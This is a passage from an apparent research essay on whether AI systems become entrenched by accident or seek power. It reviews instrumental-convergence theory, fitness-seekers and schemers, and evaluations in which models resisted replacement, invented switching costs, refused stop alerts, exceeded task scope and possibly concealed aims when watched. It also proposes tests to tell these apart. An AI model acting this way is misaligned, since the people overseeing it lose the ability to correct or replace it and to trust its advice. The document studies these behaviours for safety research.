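As far as anyone knows, none of the systems that these institutions struggled to remove did anything to stay in place. Power-seeking requires a system to act to pursue its own goals. The housing office's chatbot would be seeking power if it misled staff about a rival so that it could keep writing their letters.

Many researchers expect such behaviour from advanced AI because of an argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. A system can't write letters or cure diseases once someone has switched it off, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. Money, information and computing power also help with most goals. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence* because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. If he is right, a developer could produce a power-seeking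 system without giving it power as a final goal.

### What the theorems show about shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. In their model, the world has a finite number of states. The agent moves between them by choosing actions and collects the reward attached to each state it visits. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

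POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the most an agent starting from s can earn, R(s) is the reward for starting there, which it can't affect, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

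The result about shutdown comes from counting. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in any of four lasting states, one of which is being switched off. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by staying on. With 99 other lasting states, "off" would be best in only 1% of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

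The theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it. They also count every reassignment of rewards equally, although developers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want.

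### From most possible goals to real systems

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's goals and situation. His agent maximises expected utility, and he assumes only one thing about its goals, that it cares which outcome occurs. A position gives the agent more power if it offers a wider choice of probabilities over outcomes. If one position widens that choice in every direction, as extra money might, an agent with random goals will almost certainly prefer it and accept at least a small risk to reach it.

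Real choices are seldom so clear. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Position Y lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers X, because Y leaves a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers Y, which gives it that outcome half the time instead of a third. So we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could solve this problem.

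He thinks the convergence argument predicts most about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because such an agent could bring about almost any outcome without giving up much. It predicts much less about agents surrounded by rivals, because trying to seize power is risky for them and means giving up other things they want. A chatbot that could at most hold on to one office's contract clearly belongs to the second group.

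Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

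Thorstad tests the counting argument with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. Turner and colleagues' reasoning then implies that most reward functions favour going in. If real agents would go in, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do. Thorstad's best point is that training does not pick values at random. Similarly, a person who helps an old woman across the street did not avoid valuing robbery by luck, even if many ways of shuffling that person's values would lead them to value it.

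This is a strong objection to predicting trained systems' goals from a count of possible goals. Thorstad's evidence about language models is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, but a model's answer may not match its behaviour. He is also mainly arguing about catastrophe, and entrenchment requires much less. A chatbot that slanted its advice to keep a contract would be seeking power on a small scale, and neither paper shows whether real systems do this.

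### Ten jobs as a system administrator

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for power-seeking in seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all older than today's leading models. The paper defines power-seeking as trying to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what a task requires. This definition covers only behaviour, so an action can count as power-seeking whatever the reason for it.

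Each model played the administrator of a Linux computer in a sealed test environment. It worked through ten jobs in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per job, and recorded its reasoning alongside its commands. A separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, acted as judge and flagged anything that went beyond what the job needed. For example, it would flag a model that gave itself permanent administrator rights when asked to create a read-only account for an auditor.

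Each model did all ten jobs ten times under each of four conditions. The instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that people would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. The judge flagged 14 of 700 runs with neither message, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the warning alone and 15 with both. The threat didn't raise the rate, even though it gave models an obvious reason to protect themselves.

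Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these 51 flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. The rates by model, after correcting for the judge's errors, were:

| Model | Tasks with power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Some of these rates probably overstate power-seeking. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its assigned job and then started on later ones in the queue or invented new ones, which Azarm and colleagues attribute largely to hallucination. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier failures and wrote that it wanted to get above 70%. The judge labeled this self-preservation, but a conscientious worker who had been told about the target might do the same. Opus never concealed what it was doing or gave itself extra access.

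The test may also miss some power-seeking. The reviewers checked 51 unflagged tasks and an unstated number of others, agreed with the judge on all of them, and assumed it was right about all 2,749. Finding no misses in 51 tasks is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 6%, four times the overall rate of power-seeking. The judge did flag all 40 additional runs in which the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, but this shows only that it notices blatant cases. Longer deployments might also produce more power-seeking. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, although hallucination may explain part of this difference.

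The largest uncertainty is how to count refusals to stop. The researchers sometimes sent a security alert that told the model to abandon its job. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both said the alert might not be genuine, although it contained the correct code. Claude received the alerts as ordinary user messages because the researchers had no way to send it official ones mid-conversation. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking. Counting them as resistance to termination would make the rates far higher, but an administrator who obeys anyone who claims authority is also a security risk.

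### Asking a model whether to replace it

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on a decision much like the housing office's. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed test scores for an installed AI system and a successor that scored up to five percentage points higher. Each model gave advice on every scenario twice, once as the installed system and once as the successor. A model's *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which it recommended keeping the installed system when it played that system, but switching when it played the successor.

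Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning scored highest, at 77.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%. A model that answered by flipping a coin would score 25%, but it would make the opposite reversal just as often, and the tested models did that extremely rarely.

Models playing the installed system often cited switching costs and risks that were not in the scenario. When the same models played the successor, they dismissed those costs and risks. An office that asked its chatbot whether it should be replaced might therefore get an inflated estimate of the switching cost, which would help entrench the chatbot whatever its motive.

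One innocent explanation is role-play. The prompt told the model which system it was, and it may simply have argued that side, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues added different sentences to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model:

| What the added sentence said | Rate without extended reasoning | Rate with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 76.6% | 33.2% |
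| We will compare your answer with the competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The successor is a fine-tuned version of the old model | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

If role-play fully explained the bias, telling the model to accept replacement should have removed it by giving the model a new role. The instruction nearly removed the bias in the reasoning version, but the other version still showed it in about a third of scenarios. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that self-preservation competes with instructions, but a model that follows instructions poorly would produce the same result. They acknowledge that the rate measures revealed preferences, not underlying motives.

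Models also answered under their own names, using real published test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. This pattern favours a company's product line more than any one model, as does some models' preference for their developers' cloud services. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores, so its low self-preservation rate may reflect too much deference instead of good judgment.

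Researchers have had a similar argument about shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues reported in 2025 that some AI agents resisted being shut down. According to Migliarini and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that conflicting instructions might explain this better than a goal of survival. For example, if an agent is told to finish a report and also told that it is about to be switched off, it may put the report first because it has misjudged which instruction matters more. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which had a small model choose between continuing and stopping, treats a choice to continue as self-preservation-like behaviour but not as evidence of a motive.

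### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Training has the same difficulty as these tests, because it rewards what a model does and different motives can lead to the same action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, sets out why. Training strengthens whatever computations inside a model lead to well-scored behaviour. To predict which motives will survive, we can trace the consequences of the actions they lead to:

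actions → task results → reward → influence in the deployed model → long-term outcomes

The post's three families of motives aim at different points in this chain. A *fitness-seeker* aims at influence in deployment, or at something that directly causes it, such as reward. A *schemer* aims at a long-term outcome and wants influence as a means to it. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives and habits, such as making the tests pass or keeping a polite tone, that together earn a high reward.

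Suppose a company trains three chatbots to write letters and rewards them for good ratings. The first is clear and polite out of habit, the second wants high ratings, and the third wants every house in the country to be brick by 2100. All three write clear, polite letters in training. The third does so because it can't affect any houses unless the company releases it. Their behaviour may differ when an office considers replacing them. The first keeps to its habits, and the second writes whatever it thinks would earn a high rating. The third has a reason to mislead the staff if it expects to get away with it.

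Since all three can score equally well, we can't predict from reward alone which to expect. A single aim that works in every situation may be simpler to learn than many separate habits, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than kinds of fitness-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out why a good score serves its long-term goal, and training may favour systems that skip this step. Mixtures are more likely if training uses only a few kinds of reward, because a few habits are then enough.

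Current models are probably closest to mixtures of motives. According to the post, much of their behaviour still comes from pretraining, in which they learned to predict text, and they miss many opportunities for reward. By the post's own account, its approach would predict little if a model's motives depend heavily on the order in which it learned things.

Unplanned entrenchment is one of the mixtures, though the post does not discuss it. GPT-4o's warmth and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for Google's cloud could both make switching harder, even if neither model aims to stay in service. These habits need not have been rewarded, since they could be by-products of training. But a mixture can be harmful, because one of its parts could be a drive to gain control.

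Fitness-seekers fall between these mixtures and schemers. They pursue a single aim across many situations, as schemers do, but they want reward or influence for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, describes several types. A *reward-seeker* wants a high reward for its current stretch of work and may not care which chatbot the office uses next year. An *influence-seeker* wants to be the system in use and would give up reward to remain in use. If developers truthfully offered a high reward for behaviour that would lead them to withdraw the system, a reward-seeker that believed them would accept the offer, while an influence-seeker would refuse.

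This family therefore includes both unplanned entrenchment and power-seeking. A reward-seeker that flatters users for good ratings may become hard to replace without trying to. An influence-seeker that flatters users to avoid being replaced is seeking power, even if it has no plans for using that power.

Redwood Research argues that fitness-seekers may not stay in this middle position. Developers who train away visible misbehaviour could end up with systems that hide it better, including influence-seekers and schemers. An influence-seeker, which at first wants only to stay in use, could also become a schemer after release. Once it is secure in its role and has little more influence to gain in the near term, even a slight interest in the distant future could start to guide its behaviour. No experiment has yet shown this happening.

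## Which measurements would tell unplanned entrenchment from power-seeking?

A habit, a wish for reward and a long-term plan can all lead to the same action, and a model's own account of its motives may be wrong or dishonest. Psychologists face the same problem with animals. A rat can't explain why it presses a lever, so they change how much it values the reward and see whether it keeps pressing.

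### How psychologists tell habits from goals

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the *outcome devaluation* test. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing to half of the rats, either by letting them eat their fill or by teaching them to associate the pellets with illness. The other half go through the same procedure with a food that the lever never produced. All the rats then get the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything.

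The lever delivers no pellets during the test, because a rat could learn to stop pressing by tasting one. A rat that presses less must therefore be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Psychologists call such pressing goal-directed. If a rat presses as much as rats that still like the pellets, they call the pressing a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers it regardless of the result.

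Adams found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, and later experiments repeatedly confirmed this, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. An action that started with a purpose can therefore continue without one. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* applies this to people who keep seeking a drug they no longer want.

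A failure to respond to devaluation doesn't always mean that a habit has formed. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats responded in the middle of training but not early or late. Early in training, the rats may not yet have learned what the lever was for. An AI system could likewise keep doing something useless because it hasn't understood that the behavior is useless.

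Suppose the housing office's chatbot often warns staff that changing products would be risky. The office could adapt the rat experiment by telling the chatbot, truthfully, that its contract will run for five more years whatever it says. If the chatbot gave the warnings to avoid being replaced, it would no longer have a reason to give them.

### Formal definitions for machines

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

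Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right, and 0.3 if it heads left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will head left. The mouse adapts only if it knows about the change, so secretly altering what an AI system's actions achieve would reveal nothing about its aims.

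The same method can distinguish ends from means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was, which would show that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. A similar test could distinguish an influence-seeker, which wants to stay in use for its own sake, from a schemer. If both learned that staying in use could no longer affect anything else, only the influence-seeker would still have a reason to try to stay in use.

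Kenton and colleagues also point out that the agent may be the process that made a system rather than the system itself. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, reinforcement learning would produce different behaviour in a different environment, but the resulting system usually can't adapt once its weights are fixed. Language models are a partial exception because they can respond to new information in a prompt. If a chatbot stops giving its warnings only after retraining, the training process has adapted to the new consequences, and we have no evidence that the chatbot itself aimed at anything.

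Before testing a system, we can ask whether its task gives it a reason to influence something. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call such a reason an *instrumental control incentive*. Suppose an agent makes a decision D and receives a utility U, and X is something in between that D can affect. Let U(X_d) be the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while D's other effects stayed the same. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy and some d,

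E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent can observe. This is possible only if a chain of causes runs from D through X to U.

A recommender rewarded for clicks can have such an incentive to change users' opinions, because strong emotions may make their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original preferences. The posts it recommends might still change users' opinions, but only as a side effect, since the change would not increase its reward.

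If a company rewards its chatbot for renewed contracts, a causal diagram will show that the chatbot's replies can affect its reward by changing the staff's habits. That path disappears if the reward instead depends on how people who have never used the chatbot rate the letters it writes. But these diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is or whether a particular system has learned to respond to it.

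*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

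Outcomes that an agent wants only as a means also count as intended. A robot that resists being switched off because it would then fail to fetch the coffee intends to stay on. When an agent has several reasons for an action, the intended outcomes under the full definition are the smallest set that would remove the need for the action if all of them were guaranteed. If a chatbot warned staff about switching both to inform them and to keep its contract, guaranteeing the contract might not stop the warnings.

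We can't read an AI system's preferences directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, in which we guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that acts optimally under every such guarantee and never switches between equally good options without a reason. Real systems don't meet these conditions, so the behavioural test provides evidence of intent but can't prove it.

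MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For one choice among n options, their measure is

max over β of E[ln π_β(choice)] − ln(1/n)

where π_β is the probability that an agent with this goal would make the choice, and β is how reliably it picks the better option. Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also predicts 80%, so the first term is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. It would score 0.69 if it always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random.

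When MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier to reach in a small simulated world, even optimal behaviour scored as less goal-directed, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Similarly, if almost any chatbot would be hard to remove after two years in an office, the difficulty of removing one is weak evidence about its aims.

The measure also depends on choosing suitable outcomes, because a deterministic system gets the highest score if we define its goal as doing exactly what it does. Computing it requires trying out other behaviour in the same environment, so a company could not calculate it from conversation records alone. It would also be a poor way to tell schemers from influence-seekers, because a system that can affect a distant outcome only by staying in use scores at least as high on staying in use as on the distant outcome.

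### Early tests on language models

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4 in a few short conversations. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin instead. By the behavioural test, this change meant that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It kept trying after the user said "apple" and stopped once the user said "banana".

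In a third conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have helped GPT-4 recognise what the text was. They also consider that GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and that the sentence led it to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. A message that guarantees an outcome can therefore change behaviour for reasons other than the guarantee, so a good test needs a control message that gives the same hint without the guarantee.

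In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the one with rats. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through a grid towards a goal. When the model needed a key to unlock a door, it picked up the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Whether it picked up the key therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. Researchers testing for self-preservation should expect some leftover behaviour like this and compare rates instead of relying on single conversations.

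Arghal and colleagues also used probes, which are small models trained to read information from another model's internal activity. With these, they recovered a rough map of the grid and several of the planned moves, and the model's actions broadly fitted that map. This could help distinguish a system without a goal from one that pursues a goal using a faulty map. It would be much harder to find out whether a chatbot takes its own replacement into account when it gives advice, because a conversation has no correct map to check a probe against.

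Asking models about their goals can also provide some evidence. *Technical Report* (2025) studied language-model agents whose goals drifted during a long task and found that the goals they stated at the end generally matched what they had done. But these agents had no obvious reason to hide the drift, whereas a power-seeking system might.

### Does the behaviour depend on whether it helps the system stay?

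If the chatbot gives its warnings in order to stay, they should become rarer when its contract is secure, whereas habitual warnings should continue at about the same rate. To test this, an office could randomly add one of three notes to the chatbot's instructions, saying that the contract is fixed, that it is under review, or something unrelated. It would then count the warnings in several hundred conversations with each note. The experiments above ran this kind of test with keys and bananas, so applying it to a system's own survival is an inference.

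Another sign of purpose is finding a new way to become entrenched when the usual one is blocked. Suppose the office's software deletes every warning the chatbot gives about switching. A power-seeking chatbot might start designing forms that only it can fill in. A chatbot whose effects are unplanned may already design some of these forms, but blocking its warnings shouldn't make it design more. To check for this, the office would need to count several kinds of entrenching behaviour before and after the block.

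If a test blocks one route to entrenchment and checks whether the model tries another, the model's weights must stay the same throughout. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a booking assistant's lies, it learned to talk users out of booking, but only through further training. This shows that training produced the new behaviour, not that the model searched for it. Trying another route within one conversation would be better evidence, though a competent agent also does this when a file it needs for an ordinary task is locked. The most suspicious result would be a new behaviour that had nothing in common with the old one except that both helped the system stay in use.

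### How does it react to being replaced, and what will it give up?

A power-seeking system should behave differently once it learns that someone plans to replace it. A system that became entrenched unintentionally should show no special reaction, although any adviser might reasonably mention the drawbacks of switching. The best comparison is with how the same system reacts to similar news about another system. If the chatbot warns just as strongly against replacing a different department's chatbot, it may just be cautious about new software.

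Researchers have partly tested this, with mixed results. In Migliarini and colleagues' scenarios, many models advised against a replacement when they played the installed system but favoured it when they played the successor. In Azarm and colleagues' study, threatening models with termination did not make them seek power more often. Both results could hold, because models gave advice in the first study and worked on a computer in the second. Neither study compared models' responses to news about themselves with their responses to similar news about another system.

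We can also measure what a system will give up to stay in use. Suppose the chatbot can design either a form that works with any product and scores 90 out of 100 for usability, or a form that only the chatbot can fill in. By varying the second form's score, the office could find how many points the chatbot will give up for the form that protects its position. If the entrenchment is unplanned, the chatbot should not consistently give up points for that form. As a control, the office should offer the chatbot the same choice with a second form that works only with a competitor.

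Migliarini's scenarios come close to this, because many models recommended keeping a system that scored lower than its successor. But a sacrifice doesn't always imply a plan. Some of Krueger's tiny learners accepted a loss now for a better reward later because an outer loop had copied learners that did so. A drop in performance can also be an ordinary failure. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures whether models use their abilities towards a given goal, not just whether they succeed. A test of sacrifice needs the same distinction, so the office should first check that the chatbot can design the better form.

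### Does it behave differently when someone is watching?

A system that hides its aims should entrench itself less often when it expects someone to check, whereas a simple habit should appear equally often regardless of what the system expects. To test this, researchers need matched tasks that differ only in what they tell the system about oversight, and evidence that the system believed them.

In Azarm's study, the judge flagged slightly more tasks when the instructions warned of human review, the opposite of what we would expect from concealment. In Migliarini's study, telling Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated reduced the self-preservation rate of the reasoning version but slightly raised that of the version without extended reasoning.

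The fall in the reasoning version fits concealment, but the model may also have learned to be more careful when it sees the word "evaluation". Someone who speeds out of habit also slows down near a police car, without having planned to break the law. A model that does plan, but assumes it is always being watched, would show no difference.

### Did selection spread the behaviour, or did one system change?

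If entrenchment comes from selection among variants, each version's behaviour may stay the same while people keep or copy some versions more than others. A system that plans can change its behaviour within a single version when its prospects change. To tell these apart, a company would need to record how each version behaved over time, how many people used it and which later version it led to. It could then use the Price equation to separate the effect of people's choices from changes within versions.

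Researchers have tried this kind of comparison only in simple settings. Krueger and colleagues turned an outer loop on and off to see what selection added, and used context swapping to stop learners from benefiting from their own past actions. Meta has tested successive chatbots on real users at a larger scale, but its published results don't separate changes in the users from improvements in the product.

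Evidence of selection wouldn't rule out planning, because selection can also favour systems that plan. Changes within a system aren't always planned either, since a model may change in response to a long conversation or a new instruction without planning for its future.

### Do the changed surroundings favour this system?

Unplanned entrenchment and successful power-seeking can both leave an AI system's surroundings better suited to it than to its rivals. Popularity alone should not have this effect, so comparing how well the surroundings suit the incumbent and its rivals can show that a system is entrenched, but not why.

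Here is an example with invented numbers. In offices that have never used either of two chatbots, the incumbent writes 70 usable letters out of 100 and the rival writes 75. In offices that have reorganised around the incumbent, it writes 80 and the rival writes 72. The incumbent goes from five letters behind to eight ahead, so the reorganisation improves its result relative to the rival's by 13 letters.

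Biologists can sometimes find such comparisons in nature. *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History* describes shell beds in Lake Tanganyika where fish have gathered the shells into clusters in some areas but not others, so researchers can compare fish of the same species in both kinds of area. Offices may also differ in how much they have reorganised, but those that reorganised most may have liked the chatbot more to begin with. Assigning chatbots to offices at random would avoid this problem.

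Biologists have also compared how strongly selection acts. In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (2020), Clark, Deffner and colleagues did this with *selection gradients*, which measure how quickly relative fitness rises with a trait when other measured traits stay the same. A gradient of 0.2 for body size means an animal one standard deviation larger than average is about 20% fitter.

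They collected 1,230 gradients from studies of wild animals and plants, and classified each by whether organisms had built, chosen or regulated the part of the environment that produced it. Birds' nests counted as constructed, for example. Two researchers classified them independently, without seeing the size of the gradients, and almost always agreed.

Selection from partly or wholly constructed sources clearly varied less from year to year. It also tended to be weaker, but the estimates overlapped somewhat. The results for variation between places were much less reliable, and they reversed when the analysis included only studies that measured both kinds of source. Only 119 of the gradients, from five studies, came from purely constructed sources, and Clark and colleagues call their analysis provisional.

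We could measure how strongly a chatbot's accuracy affects whether offices renew its contract. Suppose one standard deviation of extra accuracy makes renewal 20% more likely in offices that have not reorganised around the chatbot, but only 5% more likely in offices that have. Renewal would then depend less on accuracy in the reorganised offices, as we would expect if the reorganisation protected the chatbot from being replaced.

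But AI may not follow the biological pattern. Clark and colleagues studied construction that keeps conditions steady, as a nest does. Three of them had earlier predicted that new kinds of construction would strengthen selection in some cases, but the data included only eight gradients for new kinds, too few to test the prediction. An office's first chatbot may be closer to a new kind of construction. If it creates forms with unusual fields, the office's choice of which product to keep could suddenly depend heavily on the ability to fill in those fields.

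### Combining the results

None of these tests is conclusive, but Bayes' theorem can combine their results. A result's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if the system is planning to stay, divided by its probability if it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is planning to stay, or odds of 1 to 9. We then find that it gives warnings much less often when its contract is secure. We judge that 80% of planners and 10% of other systems would show this result, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

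In the second test, the system chooses a less usable form when only it can fill that form in, but not when only a competitor can. If 70% of planners and 5% of other systems would do this, the likelihood ratio is 14. The odds that the system is a planner are now 112 to 9, a probability of about 93%. A negative result on the second test would have lowered the probability to about 22%.

This calculation assumes that the two test results are independent once we know whether the system is planning. They might not be, because a chatbot that isn't planning could produce both by playing a science fiction character that fears being replaced. A non-planner that gave the first result would then be more likely to give the second. If its chance of doing so were 35% instead of 5%, the second likelihood ratio would fall from 14 to 2, and the final probability from 93% to 64%.

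The conclusion also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the original two results would have raised the probability only to about 53%. Nobody knows the right prior for deployed chatbots, so a report of such tests should give the likelihood ratios, which readers can apply to their own priors.

### What the four cases show

The table below applies the tests to GPT-4o, the spiral personas, code that favours its developer's cloud services and the Pentagon's use of Claude. "No test" means that no study or report discussed above tested the question.

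| Test | GPT-4o | Spiral personas | Code | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when staying is assured | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Finds another route when blocked | Users protested; no sign that the model sought a route | Users moved personas to other companies' models | Rarely used its own provider if the prompt's list left it out | No sign |
| Reacts to news of replacement | Users did; nobody studied the model's replies | Some texts ask for continued existence | No test | Some staff delayed; no sign that Claude did |
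| Gives up performance to stay | No test | No test | No test | No test |
| Acts differently when watched | No test | Two chatbots exchanged encoded messages | No test | No test |
| Spreads by selection | Unclear; updates also changed the model | Probably, as people copied some texts more than others | Unclear | No evidence |
| Surroundings favour it over rivals | Probably, for attached users | They favour the persona more than the model | They favour the developer's cloud | Probably, through prompts and workflows |

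The evidence in all four cases fits unplanned entrenchment, at least in part, but nobody ran the tests most likely to reveal planning. Much of the resistance to replacement came from people, who had their own reasons for it. The personas' texts contain the clearest signs of purpose, but Lopez's evidence doesn't show whether the plans in those texts helped the personas spread.

In the code study, the agents hardly ever ignored a list of services that left out their developer's cloud. A system determined to promote that cloud might have ignored the list, but a cautious planner would also have followed it, so this is only weak evidence against planning.

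OpenAI may still be able to learn more about GPT-4o from old conversations, since some users probably discussed the final retirement with the model before it happened. Researchers could compare how often GPT-4o urged these users to protest with how often it urged people to protest about something else, such as a cancelled television series. If the rates were similar, GPT-4o was probably just agreeing with upset users. If it urged protest much more often about its own retirement, that would be some evidence of power-seeking, though role-play could also explain it.

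### Limits of the tests

Selection can produce habits that look purposeful. If warnings helped keep customers only when a contract was about to expire, selection could favour a chatbot that gives warnings only when someone mentions renewal. This chatbot would stop giving warnings when its contract was secure and start again when someone talked of replacing it, without planning to stay.

Testing a system in unfamiliar situations can help distinguish unplanned entrenchment from power-seeking. Ward and colleagues discuss a system trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. The system appeared to be pursuing the coin, but when researchers put the coin elsewhere, it ignored the coin and ran to the right. Systems trained with coins in varied places did go after them. The office could test its chatbot by announcing that a lottery will decide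 the renewal. The word "renewal" might still trigger warnings out of habit, but a planner that correctly interpreted the announcement would predict that its warnings could no longer affect the decision.

A planner can also imitate a system that acts out of habit. If it suspects a test, it may keep giving warnings after learning that its contract is secure. A result that planners and other systems are equally likely to produce has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help distinguish them. Evidence from inside the model, such as results from Arghal's probes, might then be more useful than further behavioural tests. But a planner that always acts as if it had only a harmless habit can do little to protect its position.

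Many real cases are probably mixtures. A model might warn users about switching mostly because its training data is full of cautious advice, and partly to avoid being replaced. Its developer might also keep the warnings because they help retain customers. In such cases, it would be more useful to measure how much of the behaviour depends on whether the system could be replaced than to estimate the probability that it is "planning". If warnings fell from 40 to 30 per 100 conversations when the chatbot's contract was secure, about a quarter of them would depend on whether it could be replaced, though the other three quarters could still make it hard to replace.

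## How dangerous is entrenchment without intent, and what would reduce it?

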